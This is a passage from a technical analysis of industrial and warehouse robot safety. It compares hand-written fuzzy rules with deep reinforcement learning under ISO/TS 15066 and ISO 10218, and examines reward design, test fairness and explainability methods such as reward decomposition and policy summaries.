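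Lettera's risk assessment for the factory test used a simpler procedure, rating the severity and probability of 29 hazards, but it produced the same kind of rules. Four of the hazards led to run-time checks that trigger an emergency stop if the data arrive too slowly, a software module shuts down, the estimated speed exceeds the maximum, or nobody has set the speed limits.

Two of the most serious hazards led to no rule. The vision system might fail to recognise a person, or it might miscalculate the closest points. Lettera rated both as catastrophic but improbable, found no measure against them, and left both at medium risk after the assessment. A rule needs a condition that the program can measure, and a program that has missed a person has no signal of the error. A second, independent sensor could provide one.

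In *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) monitor a lathe and a small robot arm with cameras that read markers on the machine parts and antennas that track radio tags on parts and workers' clothing. The rules come from experts, a risk analysis and the EU's machinery regulation. Under one rule, if the lathe is on and in automatic mode while its door guard is open, the system treats the guard as tampered with. It then raises an alarm or stops the machine. These rules are crisp because, for this purpose, a door guard is either open or closed.

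The paper claims that checking the guard with both sensors reduces missed hazards and false alarms at once, but the effect depends on whether the rule combines their readings with "and" or "or". Suppose each sensor independently detects an open guard 95% of the time. If the rule requires both sensors to detect it, the system catches about 90% of cases. If either sensor is enough, the system catches 99.75%, but it also stops the lathe for every false alarm from either one.

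The rules must also define "stop." Cutting the power is safer, but it may ruin a workpiece after hours of machining. For hazards that involve only the robot, Di Paco and colleagues prefer a controlled stop that keeps the power on and lets the lathe continue. Their prototype was still in testing, and they report no measured reduction in accidents or stoppages.

### What the standard settles and what the designer chooses

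A rule base built on ISO/TS 15066 mixes requirements with design decisions, and its wording doesn't show which is which.

| Part of the system | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| The terms of the separation distance | the specification |
| A stop when the person is closer than S | the specification |
| The person's speed | 1.6 m/s, unless the designer measures it |
| Reaction time, stopping time and braking distance | measurements on the actual robot |
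| Intrusion distance C | a related standard, ISO 13855, and the placing of the sensors |
| How the robot slows down beyond S | the designer |
| Labels, membership functions and the operator for "and" | the designer |
| Lettera's factor α and the limit of 2S | the designer |

Even the measured terms leave room for judgement. To find the stopping time, Lettera stretched the arm out fully, swung it at maximum speed and stopped it suddenly, which is a sensible worst case. Lettera took the reaction time from the rate at which the program published new distances, about ten per second. This gives the interval between readings, but leaves out the time the robot's controller needs to respond and the possibility that a reading is already old when it appears. In the worked example, a true reaction time of 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s would raise S from 1.21 to 1.73 m. Lettera also chose C to make the zone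 in which the robot stops easier to see in the experiment, which is reasonable for a demonstration, but a reader couldn't tell this from the five rules.

In the 2020 warehouse study, the fuzzy module's designers had to make the same kinds of choices, which were harder because the robot drives around.

### Which standards apply in late 2026

Anyone who now writes rules from ISO/TS 15066 should also use the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) and The Robot Report, this edition consolidates the requirements for collaborative applications that used to be separate in ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into a workplace.

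ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package still contains the 2016 text of ISO/TS 15066 alongside the two new parts of ISO 10218. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot manufacturer's view, predicts that the older specification will eventually become a standard of its own. Each rule in a rule base that cites a clause of ISO/TS 15066 needs a matching reference to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, and someone has to check that the requirement hasn't changed.

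ISO 10218 covers robot arms. The international standard for driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses is ISO 3691-4, which treats them as industrial trucks. In the United States, ANSI R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including mobile platforms that carry an arm. A company that wanted to sell a warehouse robot like the one in the Ericsson studies could use the separation distance, because the physics behind it is sound, but an assessor would check the robot against the standards for mobile machines.

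ISO 13849, which applies to machine control systems in general, covers how reliable the safety function must be. Designers assess whether the injury would be minor or irreversible, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. These answers determine the required **performance level**, from a to e. For example, level d is required if a robot could permanently injure people and works near them all day, but they have a fair chance of getting out of its way.

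Level d means that the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is at least one in ten million but less than one in a million. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act, whether or not anybody is nearby. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running for 4,000 hours a year, would have fewer than four such failures a year on average. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the upper limit, engineers would need about three million hours without a failure, whereas Lettera's laboratory plots cover 50 and 70 seconds.

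Designers therefore establish the level by showing that the control system has a suitable structure, reliable components and the ability to detect its own faults, and that a single cause is unlikely to disable all its channels. Lettera's emergency stop buttons had to reach level d with a category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sorts robots into two classes for functional safety, according to the American standards body ANSI, so designers can't simply copy the required level from an older project.

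European law distinguishes between safety functions that learn and those that don't. The EU's new machinery regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Di Paco and colleagues read the regulation as permitting AI-based safety functions. But for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in, the manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying conformity. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and range of movement.

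A hand-written rule base doesn't learn, so it falls outside this category. But the category could still include the system around it, because both Lettera's five rules and the lathe's rules rely on trained networks to recognise people. It is less clear how the wording applies to a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it, as is usual in safety work.

### Traceable to a standard, but not compliant with it

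A rule is traceable if a reviewer can follow it back to the requirement or hazard that it came from. The two fuzzy rules with limits at 0.5 and 1.21 m are traceable because a reviewer can recalculate both limits. If the robot gets new brakes, an engineer also knows which numbers to change. If a neural network is trained to keep the robot at a safe distance instead, a reviewer can't trace its weights back to clauses in the standard. Traceability is an advantage in an assessment, and ISO 13849 includes readable and testable software among its aims.

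Compliance requires more, and Lettera's system falls short in two ways. First, its rules refer to every term of the standard formula, but whenever α is below 1 they produce a shorter distance than the formula does with the same speeds, so the robot keeps moving where the formula would stop it. Lettera presents this as an improvement in productivity, and it may be harmless in many situations, but a manufacturer would have to prove that. Standards are voluntary in the EU, so the manufacturer may depart from one and show by other means that the machine meets the law's safety requirements, but five plausible rules and a few recorded runs are not enough to show this.

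The second shortfall would remain even if α were always 1. The thesis's abstract describes the technology as compliant with ISO 10218, but according to its own risk assessment, the speed-control software and the vision system do not reach the minimum performance level that Part 2 requires. They ran on ordinary desktop computers, and the fail-safe mechanisms and redundancy were incomplete. The team took sound precautions for testing an uncertified system in the factory. They replaced drilling and riveting with pauses of the same length, and a colleague stood outside the cell with an emergency button.

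The failure rate is based on component failures, so it doesn't count errors the network makes on working hardware, such as overlooking a worker in an unusual posture. The assessor needs separate evidence of how often the network misses people and under what conditions.

Di Paco and colleagues connected the rules to the machine more carefully. Their program sends its "ready" signal to the lathe's safety controller through two channels. If the signal is interrupted or the channels don't match, the machines stop. The robot can't enter its collaborative mode without active supervision. They still describe determining the supervisory system's performance level as a challenge.

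A designer can avoid much of the problem by having a certified device, such as a safety laser scanner, stop the robot, and letting the fuzzy rules choose only its speed. The device then enforces the separation distance whatever the rules do, as a shield does for a learned policy. A bad rule would cause needless stops, but it couldn't keep the robot moving towards a person. But this also removes most of the gain from Lettera's rules, because the device would stop the robot at the full standard distance, which α could no longer shorten. The rules could still save time farther out by slowing the robot early, so that the separation distance it needs shrinks before the person comes within it.

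## Do fuzzy rules or deep reinforcement learning reduce risk better?

The most direct evidence comes from the Ericsson warehouse robot. *Safety vs. Efficiency* (Terra, Riaz and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of its risk mitigation module with the navigation software running alone. For one version, the researchers wrote fuzzy rules by hand, based on ISO/TS 15066. For the other, they trained three deep Q-networks with different structures. All the tests took place in a simulated warehouse.

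Every version improved safety, by up to 26% on the study's measure. The fuzzy rules did so without making the robot less efficient, while reinforcement learning reduced its efficiency by 26%. If efficiency means deliveries per hour, a warehouse using reinforcement learning would need about 135 robots to do the work of 100 without it.

The rules clearly have the better efficiency figures. The safety figure doesn't show which method is safer, because "up to 26%" is the best result among all the versions and could have come from either the rules or a network. A better safety score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. If a score measured the time a robot spends close to people, for example, it could improve by 26% while the number of collisions stayed the same.

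The three networks also differed in design, as Iucci explains. One was a fully connected network, the simplest kind. Another was a convolutional network that scanned a series of successive moments, so it could detect that an obstacle had been getting closer. The third was a hybrid of the two. The convolutional network chose safer actions than the fully connected one but was much less efficient, and the hybrid did worse than expected. Looking back in time may have helped because the learner's state contains distances but not how fast they are changing. If Terra and colleagues had tried only one network, they might have reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning.

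### Did both methods get the same chance?

The fuzzy module reacted only to the nearest obstacle. If a shelf stands 0.5 m to the robot's left and a person is 0.7 m ahead, the module reacts only to the shelf, whereas a network can react to both. This gives the networks a safety advantage, but also more obstacles to slow down for. Some of the fuzzy module's efficiency may therefore come from ignoring all but the nearest obstacle.

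A designer could remove this difference without writing half a million rules. The program could apply the same short rule base separately to each of the 12 sectors of the robot's view and use the lowest of the 12 speed scales. The robot would then slow down for the shelf or the person, whichever required more caution.

Both methods chose a speed scale of 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 for each wheel, which makes 16 possible pairs. Iucci notes that using the same outputs made the comparison possible, but these outputs can be harder for a learner to use than for people writing rules. In 12 of the 16 pairs, the two wheels have different scales, so a robot that navigation is driving straight ahead would veer to one side. People writing rules can ignore the pairs they don't need, while a learner that explores at random picks one of those 12 pairs three quarters of the time and has to learn from experience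 that they seldom help.

The learner also depended on a reward function that people had designed. A patent application for a similar warehouse learner, *METHODS FOR RISK MANAGEMENT FOR AUTONOMOUS DEVICES AND RELATED NODE* (2022), gives an example with the same four speed scales:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −10 |
| Obstacle in the critical zone | −5 |
| Obstacle in the warning zone | −1 |
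| Robot has travelled more than 0.5 m | +10 |
| None of these | −0.05 |

The 2020 study may have used other numbers, but these show how easily a reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. A robot that stands still for three steps while a person walks past within the critical zone loses 15 points, more than it would lose by hitting the person. The reward for travelling half a metre also offsets the penalty for a collision.

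With a reward like this one, the original Ericsson design could also have rewarded caution directly, because braking could shrink a zone enough to end the penalty even though the person was no farther away. A robot that learned this would have a reason to move very slowly whenever anything was near, which could have added to the shortage of close encounters that Iucci blamed.

### What happened when Iucci rebuilt the learner

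Iucci's 2021 redesign combined fixed zones, 12 speed scales and a new reward with a separate Q-value for each of its five parts. Iucci kept only the fully connected network out of the three because it trains faster and is easier to explain, although the convolutional network had been safer.

The redesign cured the old habit of always choosing 0.0 or 0.4. Over a couple of days of simulated driving, the network made 52,233 choices, with an average speed scale of 0.77. Iucci published the counts, and adding them up by zone gives these shares:

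| Nearest obstacle | Stop | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the critical zone | 46% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
| In the warning zone | 14% | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| In the safe zone | 6% | 29% | 31% | 34% |
| *Random choice among the 12 scales* | *8%* | *33%* | *33%* | *25%* |

The thesis describes a scale of 0.8 as slowing down, but its totals agree only if 0.8 counts as keeping the speed, so the last row uses that definition.

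In the critical zone, the network had clearly learned to stop more often, but it still kept or raised the robot's speed in 31% of its choices. In the other two zones, its choices were close to random. Iucci takes the more even use of the 12 scales as a sign that the robot's choices had become more dynamic and smarter, but random choice would also produce an even spread.

These counts probably make the finished policy look worse than it was, because Iucci collected them while the robot was still learning. The network picked the action with the highest immediate reward 16% of the time early in training and 44% of the time after training, compared with about 8% for random choice. After training, its choice was among the best three actions 62% of the time. But these percentages measure agreement with the reward function, so they are weak evidence of safety if the reward is wrong. A Q-learner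 may also be right to give up some immediate reward for a larger one later.

The reward function printed in the thesis contains an error in the direction part, which is meant to reward the robot for turning away from the nearest obstacle. The test for an obstacle straight ahead is "direction > 3 or direction <= 7", which is true of every number, so the program never reaches the lines for an obstacle on the right. The test for whether the robot is turning has the same fault. As a result, unless the obstacle is on the left, the robot receives a penalty whichever way it turns, and the penalty grows with the speed scale. If the program that Iucci ran contained the same lines, it pushed the learner towards stopping for a reason unrelated to risk.

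In both places, replacing "or" with "and" would correct the test. The mistake is as simple as one in a rule base, which the reward function closely resembles. It has 31 branches, one of which gives a penalty if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone and the robot is moving faster than 0.2 m/s. So Iucci still had to write rules by hand. An engineer can find an error in a fuzzy rule by testing that rule, because it changes the speed directly. An error in the reward is harder to find because it changes the speed only through training, where its effects mix with those of the other 30 branches.

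Iucci did not test the rebuilt learner against the fuzzy rules and reports no collision rate or efficiency score for it. The new results would have been hard to compare with the old ones anyway, because the project had moved to a newer release of the robot's operating software, after which the robot moved more jerkily. Because so many parts changed together, it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the zones, the speed scales or the reward.

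### Were the new zones large enough?

The size of the fixed zones also affects safety, and we can check it with the separation distance formula. An obstacle just beyond 0.622 m counted as being in the safe zone.

A robot moving at its top speed of 0.55 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s needs about 0.78 m to stop before they collide, if it takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 m, and the robot covers 0.055 m before it starts to brake and about 0.08 m while braking. The safe zone therefore starts 16 cm too close to the robot. Adding the allowances for reach and measurement error from the earlier worked example (0.32 m in total) raises the required distance to 1.10 m. Yet when the robot was moving fast and the nearest obstacle was in the safe zone, the network's most frequent action was to speed up.

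The zones are larger than necessary for a conveyor belt or a person standing still, since the robot then needs only 0.14 m before allowances. They would be just large enough for a person walking at 1.2 m/s. They are too small mainly when somebody walks quickly towards the robot, which is also when a collision is hardest to avoid.

The reward makes this worse at short range. If the robot brakes equally hard at every speed, it needs 0.37 m at 0.2 m/s, again before allowances. But in the warning zone, which starts at 0.295 m, the reward penalises speeds of 0.2 m/s or less and favours speeds just above that. Between 0.295 and 0.37 m from an approaching person, a perfectly trained learner would therefore drive faster than the formula allows, and longer training would only make it do so more reliably. A fuzzy rule base with the same limits would be equally unsafe.

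### Where learned policies have won

Recent studies mostly compare learned policies with hand-designed controllers that are not fuzzy. A common one is the **artificial potential field**. It models the goal as attracting the robot and each obstacle as repelling it, more strongly at close range, then steers the robot along the sum of these forces. The method uses formulas instead of IF-THEN rules, but an engineer can still work out by hand why the robot turned.

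A learned policy did much better overall than this method in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026). The test used a simulated area of 60 by 60 m with cylinders and wall-shaped boxes. A run succeeded if the robot came within 0.5 m of its target and failed if it hit something with a force of more than 200 newtons, stalled for more than 3 seconds, or took longer than 150 seconds.

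| Controller | Reached the target | Collided | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Artificial potential field | 57.4% | 7.8% | 34.5% |
| Timed elastic band | 55.4% | 37.5% | 6.9% |
| Dynamic window approach | 24.1% | 73.1% | 0.7% |
| Model predictive path integral control | 3.4% | 86.1% | 0.4% |

The last three controllers are standard methods that repeatedly plan a short stretch of path. The study attributes the failure of the bottom two to their short planning horizon, which kept them from anticipating complicated layouts. One method's 3.4% success rate could also mean that its settings didn't suit the task.

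The learned policy reached its target far more often than the potential field, but it also collided in more of its runs. The potential field collided less often partly because it got stuck in a third of its runs. The learned policy had slightly fewer collisions per completed journey, about 12 per 100 compared with about 14 for the potential field. This measure matters for a warehouse that needs a fixed number of deliveries.

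The 3-second limit also affects what counts as good behaviour. A robot that stalls that long among cylinders and walls is probably stuck, but among people it may be waiting for somebody to pass, which is often the right thing to do. The results therefore show that learning can find a way through a crowded space, a larger task than choosing a speed scale, but they don't show which controller would behave better near people.

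The result was much closer in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where the robot had to reach a goal without hitting a pillar. The potential field controller used the pillar's position and size. The learned policies had no information about the pillar while running and relied on their training.

The potential field never collided, and it reached the goal safely in 90% of cases for every size of pillar. The best learned policy reached it safely in 94.3% of cases for pillars with a radius of up to 4.5 cm, and took a much shorter path. But the policy didn't adapt to larger pillars. Its clearance shrank from 48 to 23 mm, and it collided in 0.9% of runs at a radius of 5 cm and 5.3% at 5.5 cm, where its safe success rate fell to 89.4%.

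The policy did impressively well without observing the pillar, but the missing information makes the comparison uneven. A learned policy that could observe the pillar might have kept its distance from the larger ones. The lead of 94.3% over 90% is also uncertain, because the potential field's figure comes from only 50 goals. If these are treated as a random sample, its true rate could be between about 79% and 96%. Avoidance doesn't seem to have caused the potential field's failures, since it still reached only 90% of the goals when the repulsion was switched off and it hit the pillar every time.

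The results also depend on which algorithm trains the policy. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) compares three widely used training algorithms, PPO, SAC and TQC, on the same navigation task. As the robot's maximum speed rose to 2 m/s, the collision rate stayed near zero with PPO but climbed to almost 20% with TQC. The PPO policy gave way to people more often, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal in time when its maximum speed was low. A hypothetical fuzzy controller that collided in 5% of runs at 2 m/s would have collided less often than the TQC policy but more often than the PPO policy.

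How well a learned policy avoids collisions also depends on the situations it trained on. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy trained on overtaking other racing cars and another on passing oncoming cars. On one-tenth-scale cars, the two did about equally well when another car approached from the side, but in head-on encounters the policy trained on oncoming cars avoided a collision twice as often. A rule base can also have gaps, but a reviewer can look for missing rules, while a gap in a policy's training may show up only if a test happens to cover it.

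### What a fair test would hold equal

Both methods should receive the same information. If the learner gets 12 distances and a set of risk values, the rules should get them too. Both should also have the same delays and sensor errors, because a policy trained on perfect data may cope worse with late readings than a rule that stops the robot when its data are old. Both should control the same robot, with the same brakes, routes and top speed.

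Both also need comparable tuning effort. *DRL-VO* (2023) compared its newly trained policies with several existing controllers, which it used "without any retraining or parameter tuning". This saves work and avoids the risk of tuning a rival's method badly, but it favours the new policies if the old settings don't suit the new surroundings. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) handled this better for the learners it tested, training them all with the same procedure for 12 million steps. Rules don't have training steps, so a test that includes them could give each team the same number of working days and the same practice scenarios.

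The test scenarios should differ from the training ones. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* trained its learners with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 m arena and tested them with up to 21. The warehouse robot could likewise be tested with more people, faster walkers and a person stepping out from behind a shelf. These scenarios would be just as useful for finding gaps in the rules.

Efficiency depends on how the robot's tasks are scheduled as well as on the module that sets its speed. Marzi (2026), in *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics*, keeps speed and separation monitoring in place and uses deep reinforcement learning to schedule the robot's tasks so that the safety rules interrupt its work less often. The same rules would look more efficient with such a scheduler, so a comparison of speed modules has to keep the order of tasks the same.

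One overall safety score can hide important differences. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) counts collisions with adults, children, bicycles and static objects separately, and also reports the average distance in encounters closer than 30 cm. It combines the collision rates into a weighted score, in which hitting a more vulnerable person counts more. The weights are a matter of judgement, but readers who disagree with them can apply their own to the separate figures, which are also published. A report on the warehouse robot should also include the speed at impact, needless stops and the time each delivery took.

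Even with good measures, a cautious controller and a fast one are hard to compare from one result each. Designers can make the rules more cautious by moving the limit of "near" outwards, and make the learner more cautious by raising the penalty for collisions. If they run each method at several settings, they can compare collisions at the same number of deliveries per hour. This would show whether the learner's lower efficiency came with any extra safety, which the 2020 figures don't show.

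The test should also include a simple baseline: a robot that always drives 26% slower than commanded. It needs no rules, training or information about people, and would probably have fewer and milder collisions than plain navigation. If a learner loses 26% of its efficiency and is no safer than this robot, it has gained nothing by observing the scene.

Finally, the test needs enough runs. A controller that avoids a collision in all ten of its trials could still collide about one time in four. To tell a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% with the usual statistical confidence, a team needs roughly 2,300 runs for each controller, which simulation makes practical. The team also has to train the learner several times from different random starting points, because each training run produces a different network. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* averages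 its results over 30 training runs. An average is useful for comparing methods, but a company would install a single network on its robots, so it would have to test that network again.

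## What do rules explain that a learned policy does not?

The calculation that a fuzzy rule base uses to set a speed also explains that speed. Take the four example rules again, in a program that multiplies degrees to compute "and". The nearest obstacle is 0.39 m away and the robot is moving at 0.35 m/s, so the obstacle is near to degree 0.7 and the robot is fast to degree 0.75. The program can print its working:

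| Rule | Firing strength | Speed scale | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and fast | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| near and slow | 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| far and fast | 0.225 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| far and slow | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.34 |

The strengths add up to 1, so each one is that rule's share of the total weight. The robot moves at about a third of its commanded speed mainly because the stop rule has more than half the weight. The last column does not show this, because a rule with a speed scale of 0 always contributes 0. To measure a rule's effect, an engineer can recalculate the output without it. Without the stop rule, the output would be 0.34 / 0.475, or about 0.72, so this rule roughly halves the robot's speed.

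The engineer can also work out from the rules what would have changed the decision. At 0.35 m/s, the rules reduce to a speed scale of 0.9 − 0.8 × near(d), so the scale would have been 0.5 with the obstacle at 0.45 m and 0.9 at 0.6 m. To learn this from a neural network, the engineer would have to run it again with altered inputs, which is easy but gives answers only for the values tried.

The table doesn't show whether the rules are right. An engineer has to check them against something else, such as the protective separation distance. The table also doesn't show whether the obstacle was 0.39 m away. If a person was standing at 0.25 m and the scanner misread the distance as 0.39 m, the program would print the same figures.

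### Splitting the reward into parts

The warehouse robot's deep Q-network outputs one Q-value for each of the 12 speed scales, so an engineer can see which scale came out highest but not why. Iucci used one method to explain single decisions and another to explain the robot's overall behaviour.

The method for single decisions is **reward decomposition**, and designers have to build it in before training. They split the reward into parts, and the learner estimates a separate Q-value for each part. It still takes the action with the highest total:

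Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for one part of the reward, such as progress towards the goal. To explain why an agent took one action instead of another, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, subtract the second action's Q-values from the first's, part by part. They call the resulting list a **reward difference explanation**. In this invented example, the warehouse robot takes a speed scale of 0.4 instead of 1.0:

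| Part of the reward | Q-value at 0.4 | Q-value at 1.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to obstacles | −20 | −60 | +40 |
| Speed suited to the risk | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Direction of turning | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| Collisions | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Progress towards the goal | 15 | 65 | −50 |
| Total | 13 | −17 | +30 |

A list with many parts is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a **minimal sufficient explanation**. The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here come to 50. It then adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 50. Closeness to obstacles contributes only 40, but adding speed brings the total to 65, so these two are the positive reasons.

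The negative reasons are the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all the positive reasons necessary. If the program leaves out the speed advantage, the smaller of the two, 40 points remain. This is less than the 50 points lost on progress, so progress is the only negative reason. The robot slowed down because keeping away from obstacles and matching its speed to the risk together outweighed the slower progress.

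This short explanation leaves out collisions, because the robot would have slowed down even without those 5 points. But Iucci's penalty for a collision is 5,000 points, so, ignoring the discount factor, a 5-point difference means about one extra collision per thousand such decisions at the higher speed. A safety engineer would want to know this more than anything else in the table. The method selects reasons by their size in points, so it can leave out rare accidents, whose expected penalty is usually small.

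The parts also have to describe what the robot will do. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each part as if that part alone controlled the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. On the square directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall instead of stepping up. The separate Q-values showed that the value for gold was calculated as if the agent would go to the gold next, and the value for treasure as if it would go to the treasure, so their total credited the useless move with both.

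Their own method trains every part on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest total. They prove that the parts' Q-values converge to the correct ones if the learner stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks like the warehouse robot's. The older method can also work. In a simulated highway test in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), it learned about as well as a learner with an undivided reward.

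Juozapaitis and colleagues also found faults that a single total would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had added small rewards to guide the learner, such as one for low speed. These governed almost every decision, and the rewards for the actual task had hardly any influence. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extended the idea to actor-critic methods, which include PPO and SAC. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an existing reward function as separate parts. Engineers can check the result by testing whether the parts add up to the original reward.

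In one of Iucci's examples, the warehouse robot stops while moving at medium speed with obstacles all around it, including a person. Stopping scores better than a scale of 0.7 on every part of the reward except collisions, where the two tie. In another example, the robot is driving fast and turning right towards a room's exit, with an obstacle in that direction. It uses a scale of 0.9, although 0.4 would have earned the highest reward.

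The second example suggests that Iucci's charts show the points the reward function would have given each scale, rather than the network's Q-values. A Q-network takes the action with the highest total Q-value, so 0.9 must have had the highest total, yet the chart shows 0.6 scoring higher. Reward points would also explain the exact tie on collisions, since a network's estimates for two different speeds would hardly ever be identical. An engineer can learn from such a chart that 0.9 was a poor choice by the designers' own standard, but not why the network chose it.

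Charts of the reward can still help to find errors in the reward function. The direction part of the function, as printed, penalises the robot whichever way it turns, unless the obstacle is on its left. In the example, the chart looks normal because the robot was turning towards an obstacle on its right, which a correct function would also have penalised. A chart of the robot turning away from an obstacle on its right could have revealed the mistake.

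Finding a fault doesn't show how to correct it. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reward-based explanations may help lay people see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but people need further steps before they can act on these explanations. Iucci also leaves repairing unwanted behaviour to future research.

### Asking the robot when it stops

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced the second method, which is meant for people who work alongside robots. Iucci's version sorts the robot's experience into nine situations, one for each combination of three safety zones and three speed ranges. For each one, it counts how often the robot stopped, slowed down, kept its speed or sped up, and treats the most frequent action as the robot's policy.

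To answer "When do you stop?", the program first collects the situations in which stopping is the most frequent action. For the trained network, these were the three situations with the nearest obstacle in the critical zone, at slow, medium and fast speed. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical expressions, then removes any condition that makes no difference. Here it removes speed, because the most frequent action is the same at all three speeds. The resulting answer is that the robot stops when the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone.

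The program can also describe the whole policy. For the trained network, it produced the equivalent of four rules:

| Nearest obstacle | Robot's speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| In the critical zone | any | stop |
| In the warning zone | any | slow down |
| In the safe zone | slow | keep the same speed |
| In the safe zone | medium or fast | speed up |

Iucci found a weakness in the third row, because a slow robot with nothing close to it should speed up. The thesis suggests changing the reward for that situation, perhaps by adding a penalty.

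The method found a more serious fault in a network with only 1,000 steps of training. When Iucci asked what this robot did at high speed, part of the answer was "I will speed up if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone". An engineer could find this dangerous behaviour without examining the network's weights. But the percentages behind the answer fit a sample of just 33 decisions, in which the robot sped up 15 times and slowed down 12 times, and the answer's wording does not show how small the sample is.

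Asking why the robot did not do something can produce misleading answers. In Iucci's example, the robot was moving at medium speed with the nearest obstacle in the safe zone, and it sped up. The program's explanation was that the robot had not slowed down because the obstacle was in the safe zone, and that it slows down when the obstacle is in the warning zone. But by Iucci's counts, the robot slowed down in 30.6% of its decisions at medium speed in the safe zone and 30.3% in the warning zone, so the zone made almost no difference. The program gave the zone as the reason only because the most frequent action differed between the two zones, by a small margin in each.

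The summary also leaves out the risk value, one of the network's 17 inputs. It therefore cannot show whether the robot behaves differently near a person than near a conveyor belt, which is one of the first things a safety engineer would want to know.

### How often is the explanation right?

**Fidelity** is the share of decisions on which an explanation agrees with the model it describes. A printout of fired rules has a fidelity of 100%, because it shows the calculation that set the speed. When we apply the four-row summary to the 52,233 decisions that Iucci logged, it matches 18,456 of them, or 35%. Using "I slow down" as the explanation for every decision would match 29%.

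This summary already gives the most frequent action in each of the nine situations, so no other summary with one action per situation could match more of these decisions. To do better, a summary would need more inputs, or the network would have to behave more consistently. Iucci logged the decisions while the network was still learning, so the finished policy may agree with its summary more often. But a worker who relied on the sentence "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" would have been wrong more often than right, because the robot stopped in only 46% of its logged decisions in that zone.

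Iucci recognises that considering only the most frequent action is limiting. A simple improvement would be to print the frequency as well, so that the answer becomes "I stop in 46% of decisions in the critical zone", which is less reassuring but true.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and a reader may not know when. For example, if the four rules in the warehouse summary had matched every decision the network made, Ericsson could have installed them on the robot instead of the network.

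Rudin also disputes the common view that readable models generally perform worse, at least when the inputs already have a clear meaning. The warehouse robot's distances, speeds and risk values are inputs of this kind, and in the 2020 comparison the fuzzy rules were more efficient than the networks. Rudin's argument is harder to apply to camera images, because nobody can write a short list of rules that reliably recognises a person from pixels. Even the robot with fuzzy rules uses a neural network to label objects, and engineers may have to accept either an imperfect explanation of that network or no explanation.

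An imperfect explanation can still help engineers find faults. The answer about speeding up near obstacles described fewer than half of the decisions in that situation, but it was a useful warning because an engineer could check it in the simulator. But an assessor who needs to know that the robot will always stop can't rely on such an answer.

A different problem, raised by Hayes and Shah, is that people who can inspect a robot's control code may still not understand how the robot behaves. They applied their method to controllers made of ordinary conditional logic as well as to learned ones. The four example rules show why this might be useful. Each rule is easy to read, but a reader has to follow the robot through several steps to notice that it still creeps towards an obstacle 0.2 m away. A summary of the robot's recorded behaviour would reveal this sooner, although engineers would then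 have to check that the summary was accurate too.

### When rules stop being readable

A rule base that covers every combination of labels grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With three labels per input, 2 inputs need 9 rules, 5 need 243, and the warehouse learner's 17 would need 129,140,163. Reading that many rules without stopping, at ten seconds each, would take about 41 years.

The explanation of a single decision also grows. If neighbouring labels overlap, each reading can belong to two labels at once, so up to 2¹⁷ (131,072) rules can fire together. The printout for that decision would list them all, and usually no single rule would have enough weight to count as the reason.

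Even a short rule base becomes hard to read if its words lose their ordinary meanings. Suppose a program tunes the membership functions to shorten delivery times, and afterwards "near" peaks at 0.9 m and "medium" at 0.8 m. The rule "if the obstacle is near, slow down" still looks sensible, but it now applies most strongly to obstacles farther away than medium ones. Labels that overlap too much are also hard to interpret. If 0.5 m is near to degree 0.9 and far to degree 0.8, the reader learns little from either word. Designers can keep the labels in order and limit their overlap during tuning, but the program then has less freedom to improve the robot's performance.

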